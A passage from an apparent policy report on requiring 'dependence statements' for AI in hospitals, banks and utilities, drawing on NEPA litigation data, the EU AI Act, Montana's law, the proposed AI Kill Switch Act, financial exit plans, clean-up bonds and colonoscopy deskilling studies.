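The shares differ so much mainly because the researchers divided by different totals. Ruple and Race divided 115 lawsuits a year by about 51,000 decisions, but about 95% of those were categorical exclusions, the routine actions that need no study. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Revisiting Pro-NEPA Studies* accepts their data but disputes this reading. Without the exclusions, Ruple and Race's figures give about 2,800 decisions a year and a litigation rate of around 4%. The total is also very uncertain. Ruple and Race estimated about 2,560 environmental assessments a year, while the Council estimated about 50,000 in 1993.

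The rate is higher still for the largest projects, which do the most damage and have the most determined opponents. Bennon and Wilson found lawsuits against 64% of solar projects, but their sample included only 22. Resources for the Future's *Taking Green Energy Projects to Court*, which covers larger renewable projects from 2009 to 2023, found court challenges to nearly a third of solar projects and half of wind projects that had an EIS. The lower of the two solar figures is still more than a hundred times the rate for all reviews.

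A rule limited to AI in critical systems would not produce the many trivial filings that lower the average litigation rate. If outsiders could sue over dependence statements, the rate for large projects would therefore be a better guide than the average of one in 450.

The studies agree much more closely on who wins. The government won about 77% of Ruple and Race's cases, excluding neutral results, which is close to the share of appeals it won in the other two studies. But losing parties choose whether to appeal, so appeals are not a typical sample of cases. Legal Planet criticised the Breakthrough Institute for leaving out cases that ended in the lower courts. The institute's later report, *The Procedural Hangover*, added lower-court cases, bringing the total to more than 1,400. In *Another Attempt to Measure NEPA’s Impact* (2025), Legal Planet said this report was more open about its limits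 but ignored them in its conclusions.

The institute also reported 56% more appeals a year in 2013–2022 than in 2001–2015. But NAEP's figures barely changed, averaging 22 a year before 2013 and 23 afterwards. NAEP counted only 234 appeals in the decade for which the institute counted 387, so the reported increase may come from counting cases differently.

### How much delay do lawsuits cause?

None of these figures measures delay directly. The Breakthrough Institute's figure of 4.2 years starts from the publication of the agency's review, so it includes the time before anyone sued. A developer can also keep building during a lawsuit unless a judge orders it to stop, and according to the official surveys, judges seldom did.

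A lawsuit can still delay a project without an injunction, because a private developer may not want to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on something a court could stop. The Institute for Progress' *How NEPA Will Tax Clean Energy* points out that when a judge cancels an approval, the extra study can take several years. Bennon and Wilson found that projects with lawsuits were more likely to be cancelled. This does not prove that the lawsuits caused the cancellations, since expensive or unpopular projects are more likely both to be sued over and to be cancelled.

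Hurrying a statement may bring more lawsuits. Solar developers in Bennon and Wilson's sample finished the NEPA process in an average of 2.4 years. New highways took an average of 9.6 years, but opponents sued over only 26% of them. Bennon and Wilson suggest that private investors accept the risk of a lawsuit to get an answer quickly, while public agencies keep revising. Ruple and Race found a similar pattern across eight agencies, but it was not statistically significant. A private hospital or bank that wanted to start saving money with AI would probably behave more like the solar developers.

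### What the threat of a lawsuit does

Defenders of these lawsuits argue that agencies take the duty seriously because someone might sue. On this view, agencies should win often, because the fear of losing in court leads them to prepare better statements. Bennon and Wilson cite an early study of the Army Corps that fits this argument. It found that Corps districts that had already faced NEPA lawsuits put much more effort than average into their statements.

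Environmental groups also seem to choose their cases with some care. They won 35% of NEPA cases in the lower courts, compared with 16% for other plaintiffs, according to a study that Ruple and Race cite. They would probably win less often if they were suing only to cause delay. Judges found nearly 7% of the final EISs issued between 2005 and 2013 inadequate, a substantial failure rate for documents that take years to write.

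Critics reply that the extra effort goes into the wrong things. Judges defer to an agency's scientific judgement but are much stricter about topics it left out. Opponents therefore look for an effect or an alternative that the agency hasn't studied, and agencies try to study everything first, which is called "litigation proofing". In a survey that Bennon and Wilson cite, Forest Service officials often ranked the likelihood of litigation above the likely environmental effects when deciding whether a project needed an EIS.

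The plaintiff also decides what the judge considers. If neighbours sue over a solar farm's effect on a local habitat, the judge asks whether the agency studied the habitat, and does not weigh harm to the habitat against the coal the solar farm would replace. The Breakthrough Institute found that ten groups brought two-thirds of the appeals over forest management projects and won 23% of them.

Lawsuits clearly make agencies work harder on their statements, but the evidence that this leads to better projects is much weaker, because no one has been able to compare similar agencies with and without the threat of a lawsuit. NEPA's duty is open-ended, so opponents can always point to another effect the agency could have studied. A dependence statement with a short, fixed list of required facts would give opponents fewer omissions to find and operators less reason to pad it.

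### Less room for judges since 2025

All the success rates above come from before the Supreme Court told judges to defer much more to agencies. The case concerned an 88-mile railway that the Surface Transportation Board, a federal agency, had approved in Utah's oil-producing Uinta Basin. An appeals court had found the Board's EIS inadequate because the Board had not properly considered the oil drilling and refining that the railway would encourage.

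In *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County* (2025), all eight justices who took part sided with the Board. Justice Kavanaugh's majority opinion held that the Board did not have to study projects separate in time and place from the railway. He also wrote that judges owe agencies "substantial deference" on the scope and detail of an EIS. *SCOTUS Reins in NEPA*, by the law firm Holland & Hart, quotes him as writing that Congress had not designed NEPA "for judges to hamstring new infrastructure". *Supreme Court Issues “Course-Correcting” NEPA Decision*, by the law firm Perkins Coie, notes that a judge who finds a statement inadequate does not always have to cancel the project's approval while the agency corrects it.

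Lawyers disagreed about how new this was. Columbia Law School's *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition* (2025) said the Court had "perhaps clarified, perhaps modified" the standard, or perhaps invented one. Glicksman (2025), in *Seven County Infrastructure Coalition v. Eagle County*, doubted that sweeping deference had suddenly become a "bedrock principle". Only a year earlier, the Court had told judges to stop deferring to agencies on what unclear laws mean.

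Lower courts have followed the decision. WilmerHale's *One Year After Seven County* (2026) reviewed dozens of rulings and found that judges deferred to agencies on almost every part of the NEPA process. Agencies still face some risk in court if they break a specific regulation or fail to explain their reasoning.

Plaintiffs now have fewer regulations to rely on, because the Council on Environmental Quality has repealed its government-wide rules. In November 2024 an appeals court panel said the Council had never had the power to issue them. President Trump told the Council in January 2025 to propose the repeal, which took effect that April. Plaintiffs can still rely on the act itself and on agencies' own procedures, though some of those are only guidance.

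Congress has also limited lawsuits. In 2023 it exempted the Mountain Valley Pipeline from court review under any environmental law. The regulator had described the pipeline's landslide risk in recycled text. Bloomberg Government's *Permitting Revamp Passes House, Faces Fresh Test in Senate* (2025) reported that the House passed the SPEED Act 221 to 196 in December 2025. The bill would have cut the time opponents have to sue from the usual six years to 150 days.

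A different bill passed both chambers. Four senators, two from each party, introduced the Bipartisan American Affordability and Jobs Act on 30 September 2026. The House approved the final version by 249 votes to 176 on 1 December, according to EconoTimes' *House Sends Senate-Amended Permitting Package to Trump After 249-176 Vote* (2026). The bill would set deadlines of one and two years for environmental reviews. The White House welcomed it on 2 December in *Most Significant Bipartisan Victory in Decades* (2026), as it went to the president for signature.

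*Senate Permitting Reform Bill Clears Hurdle* (Jones, 2026) reported before the final votes that critics feared the bill's shorter deadlines and narrower access to courts would reduce scrutiny. In *Lame Duck Permitting 'Reform' Bill a Bad Deal* (2026), the law professor Alejandro Camacho supported the bill's improvements to electricity transmission but opposed its broad rewriting of NEPA. *Long-Awaited Senate Deal to Speed Permitting Faces Familiar Hurdles* (Lavelle and Gearino, 2026) reported that clean energy advocates were more supportive because they want to build wind farms, solar farms and power lines faster. Opponents often sue over those projects too, as the litigation figures show.

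### A written duty that nobody can enforce in court

The American government already has a large system of required analysis that works without private lawsuits. Since 1981, presidents have ordered agencies to estimate the costs and benefits of major new regulations. The current order, from 1993, gives outsiders no right they can enforce in court. Instead, the White House's Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs reads the analysis before the agency issues the rule, and it can send the draft back.

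Every major analysis therefore has at least one expert reader with the power to obstruct the regulation, whereas an EIS may have none unless somebody sues. This reader also acts before the decision, so nobody has to halt construction. But the office works for the president, so a poor analysis is unlikely to stop a regulation the president wants badly enough, and outsiders cannot use the order to force the office to be stricter.

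The public has strong influence through Denmark's complaints system, which suggests that outside pressure does not have to come through the courts, though this does not prove that complaints work as well as lawsuits.

### Who could sue over an AI system?

NEPA plaintiffs sue a federal agency, but a dependence statement would often come from a private hospital or bank, which nobody can sue under the Administrative Procedure Act. Opponents could try to sue the regulator for accepting a bad statement, or lawmakers could create a new right to sue the operator.

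Standing would then be a serious obstacle, because federal judges are reluctant to hear cases about harms that may never happen. A person living beside a planned dam knows that the water will reach the house, but someone living near a hospital may never need its emergency department during an AI outage. A patient who needs dialysis three times a week would have a stronger claim to standing.

The coordinators who lost their jobs would know the most about the hospital's fallback capacity, and their loss would be obvious. But federal judges have often turned away NEPA plaintiffs whose interest was only financial, because the act exists to protect the environment. They might turn away the coordinators too, unless the new law also explicitly protected staff.

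Lawmakers could not solve all this by declaring that anyone may sue. In 2021 the Supreme Court held that people whose credit files wrongly flagged them as possible terrorists could not claim damages in federal court if the company had never sent those files to anyone, because the error had not yet hurt them. Similarly, a misleading dependence statement filed with a regulator seems to hurt no one until the AI fails. Many state courts have looser rules on who may sue, so a state law might work better for hospitals and utilities.

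### Secrets

NEPA requires agencies to publish their statements, with the same exceptions as the Freedom of Information Act, including those for classified information and trade secrets. The Supreme Court considered the exception for classified information in 1981, after local campaigners sought an EIS for bunkers the Navy had built in Hawaii. The bunkers could hold nuclear weapons, but the Navy would not say whether it planned to keep any there. The Court ruled that the Navy did not have to release an EIS, and that judges could not check whether it had complied with NEPA, because its plans for the weapons were secret.

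A military dependence statement would probably also be kept secret, because the Pentagon would not want to publish how many hours a command could operate without its AI. Outsiders could not challenge an unpublished figure, so any check would have to come from inside the government, for example from an inspector general or a congressional committee with security clearance.

Hospitals and banks have less to hide, but their contracts with AI suppliers may forbid them to disclose prices or technical details. A judge can let the other side's lawyers read such material if they keep it confidential, but this only helps people who already know enough to bring a case. A regulator could instead keep the details private and publish a rough measure, such as whether fallback capacity is above or below one half. Patients' groups could then at least know which hospitals to ask about.

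### Liability for a wrong estimate

An agency pays no damages under NEPA for a bad forecast. The law could treat private operators more harshly, but making them pay for every wrong estimate would be a mistake, because even honest removal estimates have been badly wrong. Operators would protect themselves by giving ranges so wide that the regulator could learn nothing from them.

Since 1995, American securities law has protected many company forecasts from investors' lawsuits if the company gave meaningful warnings or the investors cannot prove that the company knew the forecast was false. It does not protect false statements about present facts. Under a similar rule, a hospital would not be liable for honestly estimating that removing an AI system would take six months when it took 12, but it could be liable for reporting eight trained coordinators when it employed four.

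An accurate statement can create legal risk for the operator too. Suppose a hospital reports that it could handle only a third of its patients without AI, and patients die during an outage. Their families' lawyers would use the statement to show that the board knew about the danger. New York's employers had a similar reason not to publish unfavourable audits of their hiring tools. Lawmakers could forbid the use of dependence statements in damages cases, as American law already does with the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports. The families could still use payroll records and witnesses, but they would lose their clearest evidence.

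### If private groups cannot sue

For many AI systems, the regulator would have to challenge inadequate statements, as private plaintiffs do under NEPA. Its strongest power would be to forbid the operator to switch on the AI or dismiss fallback staff until the regulator had accepted the statement. The operator would then bear the delay, but could avoid most of it by filing early and answering questions properly. A regulator without enough staff would cause long delays or approve everything, so it would need a deadline and the money to meet it.

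It would also need information from people inside the service. Staff who know that a fallback is documented but not actually in place could report this in confidence, and the regulator could then order a trial without AI. These reports would replace some of what outsiders contribute by commenting on a draft EIS.

Someone would still have to watch the regulator. In New York, state auditors revealed how little the city was doing to enforce its hiring law. Lawmakers could arrange regular audits of this kind and let a public prosecutor or state attorney general sue a regulator that failed to do its inspections. A judge could decide such a case by checking whether the inspections had taken place, without seeing the operator's secrets or judging how hard its AI dependency would be to reverse.

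## Which rules already require fallback or exit plans, and do the plans work?

None of the AI laws and bills closest to a dependence statement requires an operator to estimate, before deployment, what removing the AI would cost, and few address how a service would continue without it. Financial supervisors have gone further by making banks plan how to leave a technology supplier, and they can penalise a large bank that has no credible plan for its own collapse. Pressure from supervisors improved those plans, but governments mostly improvised when several large banks failed in 2023.

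### Stop buttons without a fallback

Perez, whose study of AI incidents found that most had no stop, also surveyed 40 instruments for governing AI, including national laws, technical standards and company policies. Only seven contain a binding requirement to stop an AI system or service, or to make stopping possible. They are the EU's AI Act, California's AI Transparency Act, Vietnam's AI law, two sets of rules from China and two from South Korea. Most of the seven apply to a service or its use. California's act, for example, requires a company to revoke a customer's licence if the customer alters the system so that it can no longer label its output as AI-generated. Only the EU act, the Vietnamese law and one of the Korean laws provide a way to stop a system while it is running.

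Vietnam's law, in force since March 2026, is the clearest about who must act. After a serious incident, developers and providers must fix, suspend or recall the system, and state agencies can also order a suspension or recall. But a hospital would still have to work out how to treat patients once the system was off. In the 40 instruments, Perez found no duty to keep an essential service going during an AI interruption. American continuity rules for health data, the electricity grid and banks require plans for emergencies and recovery, but not the capacity to deliver the service without AI.

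The survey excludes laws on older activities that now use AI, such as vehicle codes, so it may have missed some fallback duties. North American reliability standards for electricity contain a similar duty. The organisations that run the high-voltage grid must have a backup for their main control centre and run it for at least two hours in a yearly test. This is good evidence that they could cope with losing a building, but little evidence that they could cope with losing an AI tool that both centres use.

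Perez proposes that hospitals, banks and utilities should owe the people they serve a minimum level of service during an AI interruption, defined for each sector, such as enough to triage patients, authorise payments or maintain water supplies. This would require a minimum fallback capacity, whereas a dependence statement would only report what capacity exists. It would also make stopping powers easier to use, because an official is unlikely to order a hospital to switch off its AI if nobody can run the emergency queue without it.

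### What Europe will require from December 2027

The EU AI Act has its strictest rules for "high-risk" systems, which include AI safety components in electricity, gas and water supply, and systems that triage emergency patients. The *provider*, usually the company that develops the system, must design it so that a person can halt it in a safe state. The *deployer*, such as a hospital or grid company, must suspend use if it has reason to believe the system presents a risk.

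The EU AI Act's rules on robustness make fallback plans optional. *Article 15*, in the European Commission's online copy of the act, says that providers can make a system robust through redundancy, which "may include backup or fail-safe plans". *Recital 75*, part of the act's introductory text on artificialintelligenceact.eu, describes fail-safe plans as mechanisms for safely interrupting a system. A provider could therefore comply with a system that shuts down safely but leaves a hospital with no other way to do the work.

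Some deployers must also assess a system's effects on fundamental rights before first using it. They must consider who might be harmed and how people will oversee the AI, but not how the service would run without it. The act exempts safety components in critical infrastructure from this assessment.

The EU has also postponed the high-risk rules. An amendment in force since 27 July 2026 moved the start date for stand-alone systems, including those in critical infrastructure, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to the National Law Review. The rules will apply to AI built into products already covered by EU safety law from 2 August 2028 (Cuatrecasas, *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*).

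The European Union's amendment, *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), also narrows the definition of a safety component to systems that the provider intends to prevent or reduce risks to people's health and safety or to property. Systems meant solely for purposes such as service efficiency, automation or better performance do not count. This definition is reasonable in a law about unsafe products but a poor guide to dependence. The electricity company in the earlier example could buy its rerouting tool to save time and then dismiss 12 of its 20 controllers. If the supplier sold the tool purely as an efficiency aid, the high-risk rules for critical infrastructure might not apply to it, however much the company relied on it.

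### Montana's deleted fallback

Montana came close to adopting the duty that Perez found missing. The Montana Legislature's *Right to Compute Act* (2025) mainly protects the right to own and use computing technology from state restrictions, but one section covers critical infrastructure controlled by AI. The bill as introduced required an operator to be able to disable the AI and return to human control within a reasonable time. The operator also had to have a plan for running the facility without AI, test it, and review it every year.

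Legislators removed both duties before the bill passed. MultiState's *Montana is the First State to Guarantee Computational Freedom* describes the result as a softer law that requires only a risk management policy. The final wording, in the Montana Code Annotated's *Infrastructure controlled by critical artificial intelligence system* (2025), requires the policy to be reasonable and to consider a recognised framework, and accepts a plan the operator has prepared under federal requirements. It lists "ISO/IEC 4200" as one such framework, apparently a misprint for ISO/IEC 42001, the international AI management standard.

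The operator writes this policy "after deploying the system", when it may already have dismissed the people who could run the facility by hand. The deleted version had no estimate of reversal cost either, but testing a plan for working without AI would have been hard unless the operator had kept some staff who knew how.

### A backup that officials must consider

Representatives Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced the *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026. The bill would require the largest AI companies to be able to shut down their systems. It would apply to systems that took more than $100 million of computing power to develop and earned their operators at least $500 million in the previous year. After a serious incident, such as an AI system causing ten deaths, the secretary of homeland security could order a company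 to slow or shut down its system. Defying the order could cost the company $20 million a day.

The bill mentions backups only once. When writing the detailed rules, the secretary must consider requiring companies to be able to take various graduated measures, including "transitioning an operation dependent on such technology to a backup system" or to an earlier version of the AI. The secretary could still leave this out. If it became a rule, the duty would fall on the AI company, which can keep an older model ready but can't make a hospital retain its coordinators. An older model would help if an update had gone wrong, but much less if both versions had the same flaw.

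The bill would require the secretary to consider the risk that a shutdown would disrupt critical infrastructure. A company under an order would have to tell its users, where practicable, how the order might affect them. But only the AI company would have a right to appeal, and asking the secretary to reconsider would not suspend the order, so a hospital that relies on the AI might have no time to prepare.

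The bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee in late November, though Lieu wanted Congress to pass it before the session ended, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Lieu said the current wording would not affect open-weight models, according to a story on his office's website. Two House committee chairmen warned that those models would be hard to remove. *Preparing for an AI ‘kill switch’* (McEachran, 2026) describes two later bills, including one that would have a federal agency develop standards for controlling AI agents.

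| Rule | Status in early December 2026 | Ability to work without AI | Estimate of reversal cost before deployment |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, high-risk rules | Law, with most duties for critical infrastructure starting on 2 December 2027 | Optional | Not required |
| Montana's Right to Compute Act | In force | Removed from the bill | Not required |
| AI Kill Switch Act | Not passed | Officials must consider requiring a backup, which could be an older AI | Not required |

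### Planning to leave a supplier

European financial law already contains much of what a dependence statement would need. An *exit plan* sets out how a regulated firm would leave a technology supplier without interrupting its own services. The EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA), which has applied since January 2025, requires banks, insurers and other financial firms to have an exit strategy for outside technology services that support a critical or important function. Shelby points out that an AI system that supports a financial service counts as technology under DORA. A bank that relies on another company's model to screen payments should therefore already have a plan for leaving it.

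The plan must cover the failure of the supplier, a decline in the quality of its service and the end of the contract. The firm has to identify alternatives, work out how to move the service and its data to another supplier or bring them in-house, and test the plan. Before it signs a contract for an important function, it must also assess its *concentration risk*, meaning whether the supplier would be hard to replace and whether the firm already depends on it for other things. It must then weigh the costs and benefits of alternatives, such as using several suppliers. The firm makes this assessment while it can still choose something else, as with the statement Judge Wright wanted for the breeder reactor.

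Each firm also keeps a register of its technology contracts in a standard EU format. For important services, it chooses from fixed answers to report how hard it would be to replace the supplier, how hard it would be to bring the service in-house and how much damage losing the service would do. It also reports whether it has an exit plan. Together, these answers are close to a one-page dependence statement, and a supervisor can sort thousands of them by computer. But the answers are categories, so they can't be used to compare the cost of leaving with the benefit of staying.

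Under the European Banking Authority's 2019 guidelines on outsourcing, banks planning an exit were supposed to estimate how many people, how much money and how much time it would take. The authority gave an analysis of the likely costs and timing as an example of how to test an exit plan, so a bank could do the test on paper without moving anything.

These European rules allow a bank to plan on replacing one AI supplier with another, and none requires it to be able to work without AI. Many banks' replacement plans could fail at the same time. If a large AI supplier collapsed, hundreds of banks might turn to the same two or three rivals in the same week, though each bank's plan may have assumed that it would be the only new customer.

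As a last resort, European authorities can also order financial firms to stop using a critical supplier that has not dealt with serious risks. In November 2025 the EU named the first 19 critical suppliers. They included the largest cloud companies, but no company whose main business was developing AI models.

### Leaving in a hurry

British regulators distinguish a planned exit from a *stressed exit*, in which a firm must leave a supplier that has failed or become insolvent. Since March 2022 the Prudential Regulation Authority, which supervises banks and insurers, has expected firms to plan for both kinds in every important outsourcing contract. It lets firms choose how they would leave, as long as their important services continue. Shelby explains that each firm sets an *impact tolerance*, the most disruption to a service that it considers tolerable, and must show that it could stay within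 that limit in severe but plausible scenarios.

AI can fail without interrupting service. In one of Shelby's examples, a bank starts serving a different group of customers, and its credit-scoring model continues to process every application on time but makes steadily worse decisions. Because the service never stops, the bank does not exceed a limit on outage length and has no obvious moment to start its exit plan. It would need to decide in advance how many bad decisions count as a failure, and then check for them.

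Shelby also argues that banks usually have separate teams for AI governance and resilience, and that the two rarely share a register. A model could therefore pass a fairness review without anyone asking how the bank would manage without it. The paper gives no figures on how often this happens, but the Pentagon discovered a similar gap when it had to ask its commands how much they used Claude.

### Evidence on whether firms could leave

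Supervisors keep individual exit plans confidential, so outsiders know little about their quality. The EU's financial supervisors have published results from a 2024 trial of the contract registers required by DORA. About 1,000 firms took part, and only 6.5% of their registers passed all 116 data-quality checks. About half of the others failed fewer than five checks, and the firms were new to the format. Even so, a firm without a reliable list of its contracts will find it hard to plan an exit from them.

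One well-documented planned exit in Britain went badly. After the bank TSB was split off from Lloyds Banking Group, it kept paying to use Lloyds's computer systems. In April 2018, after more than two years of preparation, TSB moved its 5.2 million customers to a new platform. The data moved successfully, but the platform immediately began to fail, locking customers out of their accounts. TSB did not return to normal until December.

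Lloyds had contributed £450 million to the cost of the move. The failure cost TSB about £330 million more in 2018, and regulators fined it £48.65 million in 2022. TSB had chosen its own timetable and could still use its old supplier's system while it prepared, advantages it would not have had in a stressed exit. The case is well known because the move failed, while other banks have changed systems without making the news, so it shows how expensive an exit can be but doesn't establish the usual cost.

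### Living wills

A *resolution plan*, also called a living will, is a large bank's plan for being wound down in an orderly way. Congress began requiring them in 2010, after the government rescued several banks in the financial crisis. Like a dependence statement, a resolution plan describes an exit that its author hopes never to make, and the author benefits if the exit looks easy.

The largest banks filed their first plans in 2012. In August 2014 the Federal Reserve and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) criticised the latest plans from 11 banks. The agencies said the plans made unrealistic assumptions about how customers, trading partners and regulators would behave in a crisis, and that the banks had failed to make, or even identify, the structural changes that would make them easier to wind down. The FDIC's board judged the plans not credible, but the Federal Reserve did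 not formally agree. The law allows penalties only when both agencies reject a plan, so the banks faced none.

In April 2016, the agencies jointly rejected the plans of five banks, including JPMorgan Chase and Bank of America. If a bank does not correct its plan, the agencies can require it to hold more capital or more cash, or can limit its growth and activities. If it still has not corrected the plan two years after those penalties begin, they can order it to sell businesses. By December, four of the five banks had satisfied the agencies. Wells Fargo had not, so the agencies barred it from setting up new international banking units or buying non-bank companies. It corrected its plan within months.

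Besides writing plans, banks simplified their corporate structures and placed money in the subsidiaries that would need it in a crisis. They also rewrote contracts so that trading partners and suppliers could not leave as soon as the parent company failed. Other rules introduced after the financial crisis encouraged some of the same changes, so the plans were not the only cause. Some problems remained after many rounds of review. In June 2024, 12 years after the first filings, the agencies found weaknesses in how four of the largest banks planned to unwind their derivatives, which are contracts whose value depends on things such as interest rates or share prices.

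### The failures of 2023

Silicon Valley Bank failed on 10 March 2023, the day after its customers withdrew $42 billion. Its parent company did not have to file a resolution plan under the 2010 law, because the government had relaxed the rules for banks of its size. The bank had sent a separate plan to the FDIC in December 2022, which left little time to review it. Two days after the failure, the government promised to protect all deposits, including those above the insurance limit, at Silicon Valley Bank and Signature Bank, which had also failed.

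Credit Suisse was a better test, because the Swiss authorities had spent years preparing to wind it down. When it came close to collapse that March, they arranged for UBS to take it over, with large public guarantees. The Financial Stability Board, an international group of financial authorities, later concluded that the Swiss authorities could have carried out the resolution plan instead. That may be true, but nobody had tried it on a bank of that size, and the authorities feared making a wider panic worse.

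A hospital regulator with an approved fallback plan could hesitate in the same way, because it would not want the first full day without AI to fall on a busy day during an emergency. Regular practice on quiet days would give the people who had to order the plan's use more confidence in it.

The FDIC tightened its requirements in 2024, telling the largest banks it insures not to base their plans on finding a buyer over a weekend. A year later it stopped requiring them to describe a full strategy for a hypothetical failure and focused on the facts it would need to sell a failed bank quickly. This is partly sensible, because a list of key staff and contracts is easier to check than a description of a future crisis. But a regulator that asks only for facts may never find out that the exit would not work.

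### Setting money aside

Governments often require a mining or drilling company to provide a *clean-up bond*, which is cash or a financial guarantee that pays for the clean-up if the company does not. The bond has to cover the estimated cost of reversal, which the regulator either calculates itself or checks. The bonds have often been far too small. The American figures below come from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal agencies for Congress, and the Canadian ones from British Columbia's auditor general.

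| What the bonds cover | Amount held | Estimated clean-up cost |
|---|---|---|
| Offshore oil and gas in US federal waters (2023) | About $3.5 billion in supplemental bonds | $40 billion to $70 billion |
| Oil and gas wells on US federal land (2018) | $2,122 per well on average | $20,000 to $145,000 per well |
| Mines in British Columbia (2016 audit) | Less than C$0.9 billion | More than C$2.1 billion |

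The offshore gap overstates what taxpayers are likely to pay. The Interior Department does not demand supplemental bonds from companies it considers financially strong, and former owners of a lease can remain liable for removing what they built. But removal is often late. GAO found that more than 2,700 wells and 500 platforms in the Gulf of Mexico were overdue for removal in June 2023.

On federal land, the shortfall has a simpler cause. For long periods, regulators did not use their power to ask for more money. The government set the minimum bonds in the 1950s and 1960 and did not raise them until 2024. That year the Interior Department also adopted a rule to require about $6.9 billion in new offshore guarantees, but in 2025 it announced that it would revise the rule to reduce the burden on companies.

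A bond based on a low estimate won't cover the cost of reversal, and the first estimates for removing reactors and Chinese telephone equipment were much too low. An AI dependency can also be hard to reverse quickly even with enough money. A regulator holding $20 million of a hospital group's money could pay recruiters and buy software, but it could not find eight experienced coordinators within days. A bond might work better as an incentive. A group that kept its coordinators would have a lower reversal cost, so it could provide a smaller bond and use the difference to help pay their wages.

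### Powers that NEPA lacks

An agency does not need outside approval for its environmental impact statement. The Environmental Protection Agency comments on other agencies' statements and can refer a serious dispute to the White House, but it cannot stop a project over a poor statement. By contrast, a bank supervisor can reject a resolution plan and restrict the bank until the plan improves. A grid operator must run its backup in a yearly test, and a mining regulator can refuse to let work start until it has the money to restore the site.

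The power to reject a plan has produced the clearest results. Living wills improved most once the two agencies were willing to use their penalties together, which took four years from the first filings. Tests can reveal problems that a reader of the plan would miss, but an exit test that a bank performs only on paper is little better than another document. A requirement to set money aside takes the least judgement to enforce once the regulator has set the amount. But companies lobby hardest to reduce that amount, and if the regulator gives way, the consequences may not appear for decades.

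The agencies could also study the living wills closely because there were so few. In 2014 they had 11 plans to criticise, from some of the most heavily supervised companies in the world. The United States has about 6,000 hospitals, so a health regulator with the same powers could not study every hospital's dependence statement as closely and would have to save full reviews for the largest hospital groups.

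## What could a statement for an AI system measure?

A regulator with thousands of dependence statements to read needs figures it can check quickly. A single total for reversal cost is hard to check because it mixes a supplier's price with guesses about staff and customers. An operator could instead report each part separately, and could test the most uncertain part, the cost of poorer service, with a timed drill in which staff work without the AI.

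### Five parts of the reversal cost

The Pentagon's removal of Claude involved several kinds of cost, and an operator could estimate each kind from different evidence.

| Part of the cost | What the operator would report | How a regulator could check it |
|---|---|---|
| Replacing the model | Price and installation time of a named alternative | Ask for the supplier's quote |
| Rebuilding workflows and data links | A list of everything that uses the model, with hours of work for each item | Have the operator rebuild a few items chosen at random |
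| Recertification | The approvals a new system needs | Look up how long recent approvals took |
| Retraining | How many people need training, and for how long | Compare payroll and training records |
| Poorer service meanwhile | Fallback capacity, the capacity the service needs, and how fast staff could close the gap | Run a drill without the AI |

The workflow estimate is probably the easiest to get wrong, because staff often build workflows without telling anyone. Rebuilding a random sample would help. If an operator lists 200 workflows and a sample of five averages three days each to rebuild, the whole job would take about 600 working days. The list may be incomplete, so the regulator should also ask a few teams what they use.

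An operator that went back to working without AI would not need a new model, but it would probably need much more retraining and have a longer period of poor service than one that changed models. Operators should therefore fill in the table twice, once for changing models and once for doing without AI. They can add up the costs in each version, but adding up the months would overstate the time needed, since staff can train while engineers rebuild data links.

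### Linking each AI component to a service

An operator first has to know which services rely on the AI. Shelby's July 2026 proposal starts with each important service, such as payments, and lists every AI component it relies on, including AI the firm built, AI inside products the firm bought and models the firm reaches over the internet. Shelby warns that such lists are often incomplete because vendors and project teams add AI without recording it.

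The firm then grades each component on two scales. *Criticality* is how much damage the component's failure would do to the service. *Substitutability* is how easily the firm could continue without the component. On this scale, the firm grades each component as substitutable, degradable or irreducible, as described earlier.

| Tier | Components | What the firm should do |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Critical and irreducible | Tell the board, plan an exit and try to create an alternative |
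| 2 | Critical, but degradable or substitutable | Rehearse the fallback regularly |
| 3 | Less critical and irreducible | Watch for the component spreading into critical services |
| 4 | Less critical and substitutable | Apply ordinary monitoring |

The tiers would help a regulator decide which statements to read first, but the grades depend on a judgement that the firm could easily make in its own favour. A component counts as degradable only if the fallback keeps disruption within the limit the firm has set. If a bank needs staff to screen 70% of its payments during an outage and they can screen only 60%, the component is not degradable. A manager who knows that some staff remain could still grade it that way. Shelby accepts that the method is qualitative for now and suggests adding a score for the time and effort of substitution. The method would also need a measure of fallback capacity.

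### Do people lose the skill?

Fallback capacity depends on how many people remain and how well they work without the AI. An operator can count the people, but evidence about their skill is mixed, even for colonoscopy, where researchers have studied it most directly.

In a colonoscopy, a doctor uses a camera to look for adenomas, growths in the bowel that can turn into cancer. AI can mark suspicious spots on the screen. In *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues (2025) studied four Polish centres that introduced such a tool in late 2021. As part of a trial, the centres used the AI on some days and not on others, so the researchers could compare colonoscopies done without AI in the three months before the tool arrived with those done without it in the three months after.

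The 19 doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies. Before they had AI, they found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 colonoscopies. Afterwards, on days without AI, they did so in 22.4% of 648. The fall of six percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5) remained after the researchers adjusted for patients' age and sex. But the number of advanced adenomas found per colonoscopy barely changed.

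The patients may have changed in ways the adjustment missed. Poland suspended its bowel screening programme in January 2022, which freed the centres to take more people from their waiting lists, and the number of colonoscopies in the study nearly doubled. Zhou (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy*, also points out that the researchers had no data on how long doctors spent looking, which strongly affects what they find. The centres with the highest detection rates had the largest falls, possibly because better doctors had more skill to lose, or because unusually good results were returning to normal.

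With the AI on, the doctors found adenomas in 25.3% of colonoscopies. That was lower than their earlier rate without it, but the difference was not statistically significant. The AI may have been partly making up for a loss of skill, or the later patients may have had fewer adenomas.

Later studies are more reassuring. *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists* (Pedersen, Mori and colleagues, 2026) covers 5,013 colonoscopies that 13 Norwegian doctors performed first without AI, then with it, and then without it again. The researchers counted polyps of at least 5 millimetres instead of adenomas. *Long-term impact of computer-aided adenoma detection* (Okumura and colleagues, 2025) followed doctors at one Japanese centre for three years and compared 4,712 colonoscopies, half of them with AI.

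| Study and doctors | Detection without AI, before | Detection without AI, later |
|---|---|---|
| Budzyń and colleagues, 19 experienced | 28.4% | 22.4% |
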